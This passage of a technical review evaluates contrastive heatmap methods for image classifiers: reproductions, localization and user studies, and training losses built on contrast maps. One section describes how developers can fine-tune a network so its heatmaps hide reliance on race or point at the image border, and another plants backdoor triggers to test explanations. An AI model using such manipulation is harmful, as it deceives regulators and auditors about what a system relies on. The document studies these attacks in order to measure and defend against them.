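Keeping only the negative regions should lower the runner-up's share, but with Grad-CAM the share rose in all five collections. Blurring the rest of the image may be enough to cause this, since losing detail should make the network less confident about which of the two classes is right and move their shares towards a half. For the same reason, the rise from 0.290 to 0.406 for birds is weak evidence that Grad-CAM's positive regions are right. The weighted contrast raised the share well above a half when only the positive regions were kept and lowered it far below its starting value when only the negative regions were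 kept, and a general move towards a half can't explain either change.

The results hardly depend on how the missing pixels are filled. When Wang and Wang made them black instead of blurring them, the runner-up's share for birds was 0.762 with the positive regions of the weighted contrast. When they used the average colour, it was 0.773. However, all three fillings produce unnatural photographs.

### Reproducing the experiments

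In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated these experiments with their own code. They first had to correct an error in the published formula for the small pixel changes. They also learned from Wang and Wang that the limit $\epsilon$ was 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, not 0.001 as the original paper states.

With these corrections, they found the same pattern on nine networks. Following the weighted contrast or a contrast with the strongest rival raised the target's probability and accuracy, while following the plain gradient or a contrast with the mean of the rivals mainly raised the logit. This fits the earlier finding that subtracting the mean changes a map very little.

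The blurring results for birds also matched closely. Keeping the positive regions raised the runner-up's share from 0.288 to 0.461 with Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the weighted contrast. Eriksson and colleagues blurred equally large areas for both methods, so the weighted contrast's advantage doesn't come from marking more of the photograph.

Eriksson and colleagues' heatmaps did not match Wang and Wang's. In every photograph Eriksson and colleagues show, ordinary Grad-CAM had much larger negative areas than positive ones, whereas Wang and Wang had reported the opposite for maps without contrast. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams displayed the maps differently, but Wang and Wang don't describe their procedure. The photographs also differed, because the new network's second-choice class wasn't strong enough on the original examples. The numerical results are therefore more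 reliable than the appearance of any published heatmap.

Eriksson and colleagues also tested photographs where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1, which Wang and Wang had left out. The target's average share was already 0.985, so it had almost no room to rise. Keeping the positive regions gave 0.981 with Grad-CAM and 0.979 with the weighted contrast, so the contrast brought no benefit. The contrast still did better when the negative regions were kept, with 0.351 against 0.442 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Eriksson and colleagues say that when one class dominates, the many weak rivals largely cancel in the weighted average and leave something close to the ordinary map. A contrast with one named rival doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts that rival's logit in full.

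A method that explains the probability should do best when success is measured by the probability, so these tests are open to the same objection as the relative drop.

They then extended the method in three directions:

- XGradCAM gives each gradient a weight according to the activation in its cell. The weighted contrast worked about as well here as with Grad-CAM, raising the runner-up's share to 0.785.
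- FullGrad also includes the contributions of the network's biases. Without its usual absolute values, it produced maps that were negative everywhere. The maps looked contrastive only after normalization, and Eriksson and colleagues left FullGrad out of the blurring test.
- On a vision transformer trained to recognize food, most Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the photograph, with or without contrast. Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, did better. In one photograph it highlighted noodles for "pad thai" and rice for another dish, and the contrast made the maps more detailed.

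Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the method generalizes well. The XGradCAM result supports this, but the evidence for transformers consists of selected pictures, and the FullGrad maps looked contrastive only after an extra step.

### Does the map stay on the object?

Localization tests compare a heatmap with a box that someone has drawn around the object. In the energy-based pointing game, the score is the share of the map's brightness that falls inside the box:

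$$\text{Loc} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in \text{box}} L(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} L(i,j)}.$$

Here $L$ is the rectified heatmap, enlarged to the size of the photograph. A uniform map gets a score equal to the fraction of the photograph that the box covers, so a high score is easy to get when the box is large.

On CUB-200, Zhang and colleagues report that the score rose from 0.582 for Grad-CAM to 0.629 for Finer-CAM, so the share of brightness inside the box grew by 4.7 percentage points. This gain is modest, but larger than the gain in relative drop. On the car photographs, the score rose only from 0.561 to 0.565. Across birds, cars and aircraft, with three heatmap methods and two encoders, the score improved in all 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 5.7 percentage points.

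This test doesn't measure the quantity that Finer-CAM optimizes, so it is more independent than the relative drop. But it assumes that the right evidence lies on the object. In the toy network, the rectified map of Q against P is 0, 0, 0, 1, because only the background cell contributes more to Q's score than to P's. This map is exactly right, but it scores zero if the box contains the other three cells. Q's ordinary class map scores 5/6, mostly because of body cells that do nothing to put Q ahead of P.

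The scores may be higher just because rival classes found in similar surroundings cancel out the background. Wang and Wang also warn that people tend to trust a heatmap because it matches the object, even though the network may have used something else in the picture.

### Planting a known answer

The best way to test whether a map is right is to know in advance what the network uses. Yang and colleagues do this by planting a backdoor. They add a faint watermark, the trigger, to some of the training images and give those images a false label. The retrained network then predicts the false label when an image contains the trigger, in some cases every time. They also use nearly invisible triggers that differ from image to image.

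They use a heatmap method to explain the false prediction, then replace the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph. The attack success rate is the share of images that still get the false label, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method found. Because the repaired photograph combines two nearly identical images, it has no grey holes and should be more like the network's training images than a masked photograph is.

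The benchmark uses ImageNet, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and a collection of traffic signs. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues compared explanations of a contrastive output, for which they cite Wang and Wang, with explanations of the output that had worked best for each kind of method. The contrastive output did about as well for FullGrad and for methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference image. In the text, they report that it did worse for Grad-CAM and for methods based on pixel gradients. Their summary of the experiment conflicts with the Grad-CAM result, because it describes the contrastive output as competitive "particularly for CAM-based and integration-based methods".

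The algebra makes the result for Grad-CAM more puzzling. Yang and colleagues had already chosen to explain probabilities with Grad-CAM, because that worked better than explaining logits. Without rectification, a Grad-CAM map for a probability ranks the pixels exactly as the probability-weighted contrast does, so the two results should be equal if their contrastive output was that weighted contrast. They may have used a different contrast, or their two calculations may differ in some other step.

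If so, the comparison between probabilities and logits is the more useful evidence. In that comparison, a weighted contrast helped Grad-CAM find a planted trigger, although the advantage shrank as the number of classes increased. The pixel-gradient and path methods located the trigger better when they explained the logit. The benchmark thus supports contrast for some heatmaps, but not as a general rule.

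Grad-CAM and FullGrad also found the watermark less well overall than the methods that give each pixel its own value. Subtracting one coarse map from another can't recover detail that neither contains.

A trigger is also easier for a map to find than the difference between two similar birds, because it decides the prediction almost by itself. The benchmark plants evidence for a single false class, so it doesn't test whether a map leaves out evidence that both classes share. Testing that would take two triggers, one that raises the logits of P and Q equally and one that raises only P's. With both in the photograph, P's class map should highlight both triggers, while the map of P against Q should highlight only the second.

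### Testing maps on people

A correct map is of little use if people can't understand it. At least one user study has tested contrastive heatmaps. Xie and colleagues asked students to match heatmaps to two easily confused labels. Contrast improved the students' accuracy, as described earlier, and also made them more confident. On a scale from 1 to 5, students with experience of image models rated their confidence at 1.6 with separate maps, 2.6 with contrast but no clusters, and 3.6 with contrast and clusters. The other students' ratings were 1.4, 2.8 and 3.4.

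After a training phase, each student saw only one kind of map, so nobody could carry over an answer from one method to another. That left about 20 people in each condition. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the experienced students' accuracy were ±9 percentage points with clusters and ±5 with separate maps, much smaller than the difference between the two methods.

The task tests whether people can match a map to a label, not whether the map is correct. In one example, the contrast map for "ambulance" highlighted a red cross and the map for "police van" did not, so anyone who knows what an ambulance looks like could match them. A false map that highlighted the red cross would have helped the students just as much as a correct one. If the network had relied on the road instead, a correct map would have highlighted the road, and the students would probably have done worse.

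Other findings suggest that human judgment is a poor test of correctness. The crowd workers in Draelos and Carin's study often preferred the less accurate Grad-CAM highlights. Williamson and colleagues cite a study, HIVE, in which visual explanations could increase people's trust even when the model was wrong.

A stronger study would show people a contrast map and ask them to predict whether the network would still choose P if the wing, the body or the background were changed. The experimenter could then run the altered photographs through the network to check their predictions. People could do well only if the map was both understandable and a reliable guide to the network's behaviour.

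## Models trained to produce misleading heatmaps

The tests in the previous section assume that the network's developer wasn't trying to mislead anyone. But a developer can fine-tune a network so that its heatmaps point to irrelevant regions while its predictions stay almost the same. Contrast maps might resist this better than class maps, because subtracting one class map from another removes whatever they have in common. An experiment on four ImageNet networks supports this for some of them, but it didn't include any attempt to fool the contrast maps themselves.

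### Changing the heatmap but not the predictions

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes why a developer might train a model to produce misleading explanations. In its example, a regulator wants to know whether a program that predicts people's incomes relies on their race. The developer finds that it does, but instead of fixing the problem, trains the program so that race looks unimportant in its explanations. Heo and colleagues did this with a small network that relied on race and sex. Its accuracy barely changed, but the two features no longer stood out in the explanations.

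The developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the model's heatmaps and the ones the developer wants. Heo and colleagues call it passive fooling when the heatmaps become uninformative, for example by always highlighting the border of the photograph. In active fooling, the heatmaps of two classes are swapped, so that the map for "elephant" highlights a fire engine.

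Training a ResNet-50 to highlight the border in its Grad-CAMs reduced its accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.1 to 74.2 per cent. The heatmap came close enough to the desired one to count as fooled for 97.3 per cent of 10,000 photographs.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the network had started to rely on different regions, which would make its new heatmaps accurate. They applied a form of the deletion test to a DenseNet-121 that they had trained to hide the brightest regions of its original Grad-CAMs. Removing the pixels marked by the original heatmaps harmed the manipulated network about as much as the original one. Removing those marked by the new heatmaps did less harm than removing random pixels. The manipulated network therefore still relied on much the same regions, and its new heatmaps were wrong.

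A heatmap method can also seem robust only because nobody has attacked it. When Heo and colleagues used the border attack on the ResNet-50 to target Grad-CAM, it fooled LRP for only 0.8 per cent of the photographs. When they targeted LRP instead, the attack fooled LRP for 83.2 per cent of the photographs and Grad-CAM for 42.1 per cent.

### The DiffGradCAM experiments

Piland and colleagues developed DiffGradCAM partly as a defence against passive fooling. They presented it as a poster in the Findings track of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. The track is for technically sound papers whose novelty may be more incremental, and CVPR publishes them in the workshop proceedings.

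They also trained networks to highlight the border, but chose its width so that the false heatmaps were about as spread out as those of networks trained with human guidance. In their first test, the networks sorted images of irises into seven types, such as real eyes, printouts and textured contact lenses. Networks trained with the false heatmaps averaged 97.7 per cent accuracy, against 97.2 per cent for networks trained with regions that people had marked as important. In the images shown, Grad-CAM highlighted the border, while all three versions of DiffGradCAM highlighted relevant parts of the eye.

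Piland and colleagues then fine-tuned four ImageNet networks in this way for one pass through the training data. They made heatmaps of 5,000 photographs before and after fine-tuning and measured the mean squared difference between them, as in their comparison with Grad-CAM. A lower value means the map changed less.

| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
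| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
| EigenCAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |

EigenCAM ignores the classes and shows the main pattern in the feature maps. Like Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ explains a single class, but it uses higher-order derivatives and discards negative gradients.

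On the first three networks, the mean version of DiffGradCAM changed much less than Grad-CAM. On the ResNet-50, the typical pixel change, after taking square roots, was 0.24 for the mean version and 0.48 for Grad-CAM. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't justify the paper's claim that DiffGradCAM is "not susceptible to passive fooling". On the ConvNeXt, the mean version did no better than Grad-CAM.

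The Grad-CAM++ results make it harder to attribute the differences between methods to contrast. Grad-CAM++ doesn't subtract anything, yet it changed less than the mean version of DiffGradCAM on the DenseNet and the Inception network, and only slightly more on the ResNet-50. Adding the mean contrast to Grad-CAM++ only reduced its change on the ResNet-50 from 0.063 to 0.052.

A heatmap can also change little and still be wrong. A method that highlighted the centre of every photograph, whatever the network, would score zero, the best possible result. Fine-tuning can change what a network relies on, and an accurate map should then change too. It would help to fine-tune the same networks without the false heatmaps, to see how much the maps change anyway, and to measure ImageNet accuracy after the manipulation, which the main paper doesn't report.

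Piland and colleagues reject masking tests for this purpose because these tests measure how the network responds to changed pixels, not how easily someone can manipulate the heatmap. That is true, but masking can still help show whether a heatmap is wrong, as it did for Heo and colleagues. Running the same test on the four fine-tuned networks could show whether the contrast maps still marked the regions that affected the networks' output.

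### Why Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should have matched

A pair of rows in the table is inconsistent with the algebra. The ResNet-50, Inception and ConvNeXt networks all use average pooling, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGradCAM should give identical heatmaps at the last layer after rectification and rescaling.

HiResCAM and XGradCAM do have identical scores on these three networks, to four decimal places. Grad-CAM's scores differ, at 0.232 against their 0.217 on the ResNet-50 and 0.111 against their 0.083 on the ConvNeXt. Piland and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from separate code, from explaining a different class, or from rectifying some maps but not others. On the DenseNet, all three methods have different scores, but the network's extra ReLU would explain that if the code took the feature maps from before that ReLU.

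The discrepancy of 0.015 hardly affects the ResNet-50 result, where the gap between Grad-CAM and the mean version is 0.175. But on the ConvNeXt, the discrepancy is about as large as the best contrast version's advantage over Grad-CAM. The log-sum-exp version scored 0.081 there, and HiResCAM scored 0.083 without any contrast, so the ConvNeXt results give little reason to prefer a contrast map.

### A shared component as a possible explanation

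The manipulation affected Grad-CAM and the mean version of DiffGradCAM very differently, even though the two are almost identical on ordinary networks. The explanation below is a hypothesis, not a published finding.

The manipulation trains the network to highlight the border in the heatmap of the correct class. Every class is the correct one for some training images, so the network has to learn to highlight the border in all the class maps. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between the logits, so shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change it. The easiest solution may therefore be to add the same border pattern to every class map. Grad-CAM would show this pattern, but subtracting the average map of the other classes would remove it. In an ordinary network, the average class map is close to zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing.

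The published numbers support part of this. On the ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM map and the mean version started at most about 0.03 apart, measured as a typical pixel difference. Fine-tuning moved Grad-CAM by 0.48 and the mean version by only 0.24, so they must have ended at least 0.48 − 0.24 − 0.03 = 0.21 apart. The two can differ only if the average class map is not negligible, so fine-tuning must have enlarged the average class map relative to the target's map. The numbers don't show whether the average class map contains the border pattern.

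Piland and colleagues make a claim about gradients that would rule this out. They write that the gradient of the true class's logit equals minus the sum of the gradients of all the other logits, because the softmax outputs add up to one. That is true of the gradients of the probabilities, but not of the logits. If it were true of the logits, then with $N$ classes we would always have

$$\nabla s_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq t}\nabla s_c = \nabla s_t + \frac{1}{N-1}\nabla s_t = \frac{N}{N-1}\nabla s_t.$$

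The mean version would then be the same as Grad-CAM after rescaling, on manipulated networks as well as ordinary ones, so it would offer no protection.

Two results fit the hypothesis less well. The first is that the maximum and log-sum-exp versions both changed slightly more than Grad-CAM on the DenseNet, although they should remove a shared pattern as completely as the mean does. These versions depend mostly on the strongest rival classes, and fine-tuning can change which classes those are, so their maps might have changed almost as much after ordinary fine-tuning.

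The second is the ConvNeXt, where the mean version and Grad-CAM changed by nearly the same amount. We would expect this if the average class map had stayed close to zero. The manipulation may instead have moved the activations towards the border, together with the evidence that separates the classes, a change that subtraction can't undo. EigenCAM somewhat supports this idea, because it depends only on the feature maps and changed by 0.173 on the ConvNeXt, compared with 0.051 to 0.072 on the other networks.

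To test the hypothesis, one could compute the unrectified map of every class before and after the manipulation. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the target's map and $\bar\Delta$ the average change over all the classes. The share of the target's change that is not common to the classes is then roughly

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta_t(i,j) - \bar\Delta(i,j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\Delta_t(i,j)^2}.$$

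$q$ is 0 if the manipulation adds the same pattern to every map, and almost exactly 1 in a network with 1,000 classes if it changes only the target's map. Under the hypothesis, $q$ should be near 0 on the ResNet-50, with a border visible in $\bar\Delta$, and much higher on the ConvNeXt. The same measurement after ordinary fine-tuning would show how much of the shared change comes from the manipulation.

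### Raising one logit does change the gaps

The gaps between logits all stay the same only if every logit shifts by the same amount. Piland and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that DiffGradCAM is robust "because inflating a single logit does not alter those gaps". In the toy network, P, Q and R have logits of 7, 6 and 0. If we raise R's logit to 5, P's lead over R falls from 7 to 2, its lead over the average rival falls from 4 to 1.5, and its probability falls from 73 to 67 per cent.

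The mean version has some protection against a change in one rival. With 999 rivals, raising one rival's logit by 5 lowers the target's lead over their mean by only 0.005. But raising the target's own logit by 5 increases that lead by the full 5.

### Attacks on the contrast map itself

Piland and colleagues report no attack aimed at DiffGradCAM, so their experiments show how well it resists an attack on ordinary class maps but not how hard it would be to fool deliberately. LRP also looked safe in Heo and colleagues' results until they attacked it directly.

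A model could in principle be trained to produce misleading contrast maps directly, because a contrast map is computed from the same activations and gradients as the class maps and can also be included in a training loss. Setpal and Liu use such a loss for a legitimate purpose, to penalize contrast values outside the object. Keeping the probabilities unchanged may fix the total of a contrast map, but not how that total is divided among the cells.

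Active fooling may be a particular problem for contrast maps, because swapping the maps of two classes reverses the sign of their difference. In a network with the sum property, an exact swap would also swap the two logits. But Heo and colleagues judged success by how closely the pixel rankings matched, so an attack could succeed by swapping the patterns without swapping the totals. By that measure, their attack against Grad-CAM succeeded on the ResNet-50 for 76.0 per cent of test images with the elephant maps and 87.5 per cent with the fire-engine maps, but it almost always failed on the DenseNet-121.

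A fair test would aim the manipulation at the contrast map, both against a single rival and against the mean, and report how much accuracy the network loses. Heo and colleagues did something similar with SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. Fooling it convincingly on a VGG-19 lowered top-5 accuracy by around 10 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in their main experiments. If fooling a contrast map lowered accuracy as much, a regulator who checked the network's accuracy might notice.

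## Using contrast maps to train a classifier

Setpal and Liu use contrast maps in the training loss to discourage a network from relying on the background. They call this loss Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy, or CR-CE. Networks trained with it do better when the background changes and slightly worse when it doesn't. The experiments don't separate the effect of the contrast from that of the loss's other features, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the contrast.

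### Rewriting cross-entropy

The formula that expresses $p_t$ through contrast maps turns the cross-entropy loss for a photograph of class $t$ into

$$-\log p_t = \log \sum_c \exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j} C_{t,c}(i,j)\Big).$$

The mask $H$, which is 1 on the object and 0 in the context, splits each inner sum into two parts:

$$-\log p_t = \log \sum_c \exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,C_{t,c}(i,j) - \sum_{i,j} (1-H_{ij})\,C_{t,c}(i,j)\Big).$$

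Both parts have the same sign, so ordinary training rewards the network equally for evidence in the bird and evidence in the water behind it. Setpal and Liu replace the context part with a penalty on its absolute value:

$$\ell = \log \sum_c \exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,C_{t,c}(i,j) + \sum_{i,j} (1-H_{ij})\,\big|C_{t,c}(i,j)\big|\Big).$$

The loss now falls when a context cell's contrast value $C$ moves towards zero from either side. If the cell favors a rival, $C$ is negative, so $-C = |C|$ and the two formulas agree. They differ only where the context favors the true class, so CR-CE is never smaller than cross-entropy. It equals the cross-entropy the network would have if every context cell counted against the true class at its present strength, leaving only the object's cells to support that class.

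For a two-class network with a single logit, the HiResCAM of that logit takes the place of the contrast map.

Setpal's slides from 2024 already contain an equivalent formula, along with early results on pet breeds. The network trained with the new loss reached 51.5 per cent validation accuracy, compared with 5.2 per cent for the one trained with ordinary cross-entropy. But the cross-entropy network classified only 5.1 per cent of its training images correctly, so it had hardly trained, and the comparison gives little evidence about the new loss.

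### The two losses on one photograph

Suppose the toy network with the birds P, Q and R gets a photograph of a Q. The body activations are the same as before, there is no wing, and the background activation is 4. The logits are 6 for P, 7 for Q and 3 for R.

| Cell | Q minus P | Q minus R |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (body) | 0 | 1 |
| Top right (body) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left (body) | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right (context) | 1 | 1 |
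| Sum | 1 | 4 |

The network gets the answer right, but only the background puts Q ahead of P. These are the losses, with a term of 1 for Q against itself:

| Loss | Term for P | Term for R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $e^{-1} = 0.37$ | $e^{-4} = 0.02$ | log 1.39 = 0.33 |
| CR-CE | $e^{0+1} = 2.72$ | $e^{-3+1} = 0.14$ | log 3.85 = 1.35 |

If the network stopped using the background, the context cell would be zero in both maps. Cross-entropy would rise from 0.33 to 0.72, so ordinary training works against this change, but CR-CE would fall from 1.35 to 0.72. To lower CR-CE further, the network has to learn a feature of the bird itself that separates Q from P.

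For the earlier photograph of a P, where the background favored Q, both losses are 0.31.

### Masks and computing time

CR-CE needs a mask for every training photograph but none at test time. Waterbirds-100 and Hard-ImageNet come with masks. For Spawrious and ImageNet, Setpal and Liu made the masks with existing segmentation models.

Contrast maps have a closed form, so using them in training adds little computation. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one H100 GPU took at most 6.1 hours, compared with 5.5 for cross-entropy and roughly 8 to 12 for the other methods. The penalty also has no weight to choose.

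### Other ways to keep a network on the object

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALS, which uses CLIP to locate what a prompt describes, such as "a photo of a bird", and penalizes the classifier for being sensitive to pixels elsewhere. *PARIC* (2025) also uses a pretrained vision-language model for guidance.

The energy-based loss comes from a comparison of several such penalties. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, take Loc, the score from the energy-based pointing game, and reward the network for raising it:

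$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,\text{Loc}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between classifying well and keeping the heatmap inside the object's box.

Two further methods don't use a heatmap. Context masking trains on photographs with the background removed. Causal Feature Alignment uses the masks to transform the images or the network's hidden features. Venkataramani (2024) reports in *Causal Feature Alignment* that the method raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds photographs from 74 to 93 per cent. This result is for the benchmark version of the dataset, where about 5 per cent of the training birds appear in the other group's habitat. Waterbirds-100 has no such exceptions, so a network can fit its training labels by learning either the bird or the habitat.

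### Accuracy on changed backgrounds

Setpal and Liu gave all the methods the same masks and trained each network three times. These are the average accuracies for a ResNet-50 with 7 by 7 maps:

| Training | Waterbirds, usual habitat | Waterbirds, swapped habitat | ImageNet | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.7% | 41.7% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| GALS | 97.5% | 54.5% | 82.7% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
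| Energy-based loss | 96.4% | 51.3% | 82.9% | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| Causal Feature Alignment | 93.4% | 72.7% | 82.7% | 73.9% | 81.8% |
| Context masking | 91.2% | 61.7% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| CR-CE | 94.4% | 73.3% | 81.9% | 75.8% | 87.5% |

With 14 by 14 maps, the results were these:

| Training | Waterbirds, usual habitat | Waterbirds, swapped habitat | ImageNet | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious, hard |
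|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.5% | 38.4% | 82.3% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| GALS | 97.4% | 63.2% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 84.1% |
| Energy-based loss | 96.3% | 51.5% | 82.7% | 75.8% | 79.4% |
| Causal Feature Alignment | 93.1% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| Context masking | 92.3% | 64.4% | 80.7% | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| CR-CE | 94.4% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 76.8% | 88.7% |

CR-CE has the highest average on every changed-background test, but its lead varies. On Waterbirds, it beats cross-entropy by more than 30 points but Causal Feature Alignment by only 0.6, which is not meaningful because the CR-CE result has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With finer maps, the lead over Causal Feature Alignment is 1.6 points, still less than that method's 3.9-point spread.

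The Spawrious result is the most convincing, with a gain of 6 points over cross-entropy and standard deviations of about 1 point or less for both methods. But Causal Feature Alignment's Spawrious figures look unreliable. Its score and standard deviation on the medium test are the same at both map sizes, and several of its entries for a related set of tests are identical to those for cross-entropy in the set shown here.

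On ImageNet, CR-CE with the coarser maps gains 0.9 points on images with replaced backgrounds and loses 1.1 on ordinary photographs. With the finer maps, the gain rises to 2.1 points and the loss stays the same.

CR-CE can be expected to reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) point out that both the object and its surroundings matter for recognition, and they identify the problem as over-reliance on the background. Rao and colleagues found a similar trade-off between object focus and accuracy when training and test photographs were alike, since background clues still work at test time. Whether CR-CE is worth using therefore depends on how likely the background is to change. On Waterbirds, it raises the error rate in the usual habitats from 1.3 to 5.6 per cent, so it is a poor choice if the birds will only be photographed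 in those habitats.

### Was the comparison fair?

GALS and the energy-based loss both have a weight $\lambda$, and Setpal and Liu left it at 1, which they call the default. But Petryk and colleagues tried several values for GALS on Waterbirds and chose 10,000. Rao and colleagues trained every configuration with three different weights.

Setpal and Liu also describe GALS as a penalty on Grad-CAMs, but its main version penalizes pixel gradients. Petryk and colleagues tested Grad-CAM only as a variant. With the same CLIP model, the variant averaged 84.4 per cent across the two bird classes on validation images, compared with 87.3 per cent for the main version.

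The published GALS results suggest that this matters somewhat. Petryk and colleagues report an average of 79.7 per cent over the four combinations of bird and habitat in Waterbirds-100. Even if the two usual combinations reached 100 per cent, the swapped ones must have averaged at least 59 per cent. That minimum is higher than the 54.5 in the first table but still well below CR-CE's 73.3. The validation images also helped with tuning because they included birds in swapped habitats. Someone without such images can't choose $\lambda$ that way, so a loss with no weight to tune has an advantage.

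### How much is due to the contrast?

In principle, penalizing a contrast map closes a loophole. Take the photograph of a Q again and subtract 1 from the background weight of every class. The probabilities stay the same, but the context cell of Q's class map falls from 1 to 0. A penalty on that map would now be satisfied, although the background still puts Q ahead of P by 1 point. On a photograph of a P with the same background, the context cell of P's map would be −1, and the energy-based loss ignores negative values. A network could thus learn to satisfy the energy-based loss without giving up the background. (The loss was designed mainly for networks that give each class its own yes-or-no output, where a common shift does change the probabilities.)

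Results on Waterbirds can't show whether networks exploit the loophole, because the collection has only two classes and, as Setpal and Liu say, ordinary class maps are already contrastive there. They attribute their lead over GALS on this collection to the form of the loss. When a penalty is added to cross-entropy, the two terms conflict in the context cells. In the photograph of a Q, cross-entropy falls by about 0.27 for each extra point by which the background favors Q over P. An added penalty of $\lambda|C|$ has to outweigh that decrease, so $\lambda$ must exceed 0.27 in this case, and the threshold varies from case to case. With CR-CE, there is no such decrease to outweigh.

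ImageNet and Spawrious have more than two classes, so contrast could make a difference there. Setpal and Liu suspect that GALS and the energy-based loss do poorly on these datasets because they steer class maps and leave the contrast maps focused on the background. Their results give this explanation limited support. With 7 by 7 maps, context masking and Causal Feature Alignment also fall below cross-entropy on ImageNet-BG, although neither uses a class map. With 14 by 14 maps, GALS and the energy-based loss both do better than cross-entropy. These two methods also reduced the context's share of the contrast map in 15 of 16 comparisons with cross-entropy, so they did steer the contrast maps, though less strongly than CR-CE.

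Two experiments are missing from the published ablations. The first would keep the CR-CE formula and change only the map, replacing $|C_{t,c}|$ in the context cells with $|M_t| + |M_c|$. This penalizes whatever the background adds to either class's score, including what it adds to both. If that version did as well on Spawrious, the contrast would be unnecessary. The second would test the form of the loss separately by adding a penalty on the contrast map to ordinary cross-entropy.

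At least one other training method uses contrastive explanations. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, 2026) uses pairs of them to separate the attributes that define a class from nuisance attributes.

### Rough masks, other networks and pasted backgrounds

To test how accurate the masks must be, Setpal and Liu randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled them until their intersection over union with the originals was only about 50 per cent. With 7 by 7 maps, accuracy on swapped Waterbirds fell only from 73.3 to 72.6 per cent, and they conclude that CR-CE tolerates imperfect masks. But most of the benefit disappeared on the harder datasets. Accuracy fell from 87.5 to 82.2 per cent on Spawrious and from 75.8 to 74.9 per cent on ImageNet-BG, both within a percentage point of the accuracy with plain cross-entropy.

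Other methods may need less annotation. Venkataramani reports that boxes or clicks, combined with a segmentation model, can replace detailed masks without loss. Rao and colleagues drew boxes on 1 per cent of the Waterbirds-100 training images and raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4 to 56.1 per cent. They used networks designed to make their own contributions easy to read.

CR-CE also works on other convolutional networks. With 7 by 7 maps, an EfficientNetV2 improved from 39.3 to 78.6 per cent on swapped Waterbirds and from 77.5 to 88.3 per cent on hard Spawrious. It lost only 0.3 points on ImageNet. The smaller ResNet-18 improved from 52.2 to 69.0 per cent on hard Spawrious. Its Waterbirds result, 53.6 per cent, has a standard deviation of 10 points.

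Anyone who has masks can also cut out the objects and paste them onto backgrounds from other classes. Training on these pictures as well, with ordinary cross-entropy, gave 90.6 per cent accuracy on swapped Waterbirds, far above CR-CE. Combining pasting with CR-CE gave 92.6 per cent. Waterbirds itself consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so the added pictures closely resemble the test pictures. Pasting is the first thing to try on a problem like Waterbirds, but on hard Spawrious it lowered the accuracy of cross-entropy from 81.5 to 43.0 per cent and that of CR-CE from 87.5 to 77.0.

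### The context ratio after training

CR-CE greatly reduces the context contribution ratio, the share of the contrast map's absolute value that lies outside the object:

| Test images | Cross-entropy, 7 by 7 | CR-CE, 7 by 7 | Cross-entropy, 14 by 14 | CR-CE, 14 by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100 | 46.1% | 12.9% | 58.8% | 9.5% |
| Spawrious, hard | 44.8% | 14.9% | 47.3% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet-BG | 31.8% | 14.9% | 28.3% | 9.3% |
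| Hard-ImageNet | 68.5% | 35.9% | 66.5% | 31.1% |

These are test images, so the networks have learned to keep the evidence on objects they haven't seen, without a mask. But the loss penalizes almost exactly what the ratio measures, and a network can lower the ratio while still using the background. The cells on the bird also receive information from the pixels around it, as the masking experiments of Aniraj and colleagues suggested, and CR-CE doesn't penalize anything in those cells. Training with it may even cause the network to move background information into them.

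The ratio does not reliably indicate robustness for the other methods either. On hard Spawrious with 7 by 7 maps, GALS lowered the ratio from 44.8 to 28.1 per cent, but accuracy fell by almost 3 points. On Waterbirds, the energy-based loss raised the ratio from 46.1 to 56.0 per cent, while accuracy in swapped habitats rose by almost 10 points.

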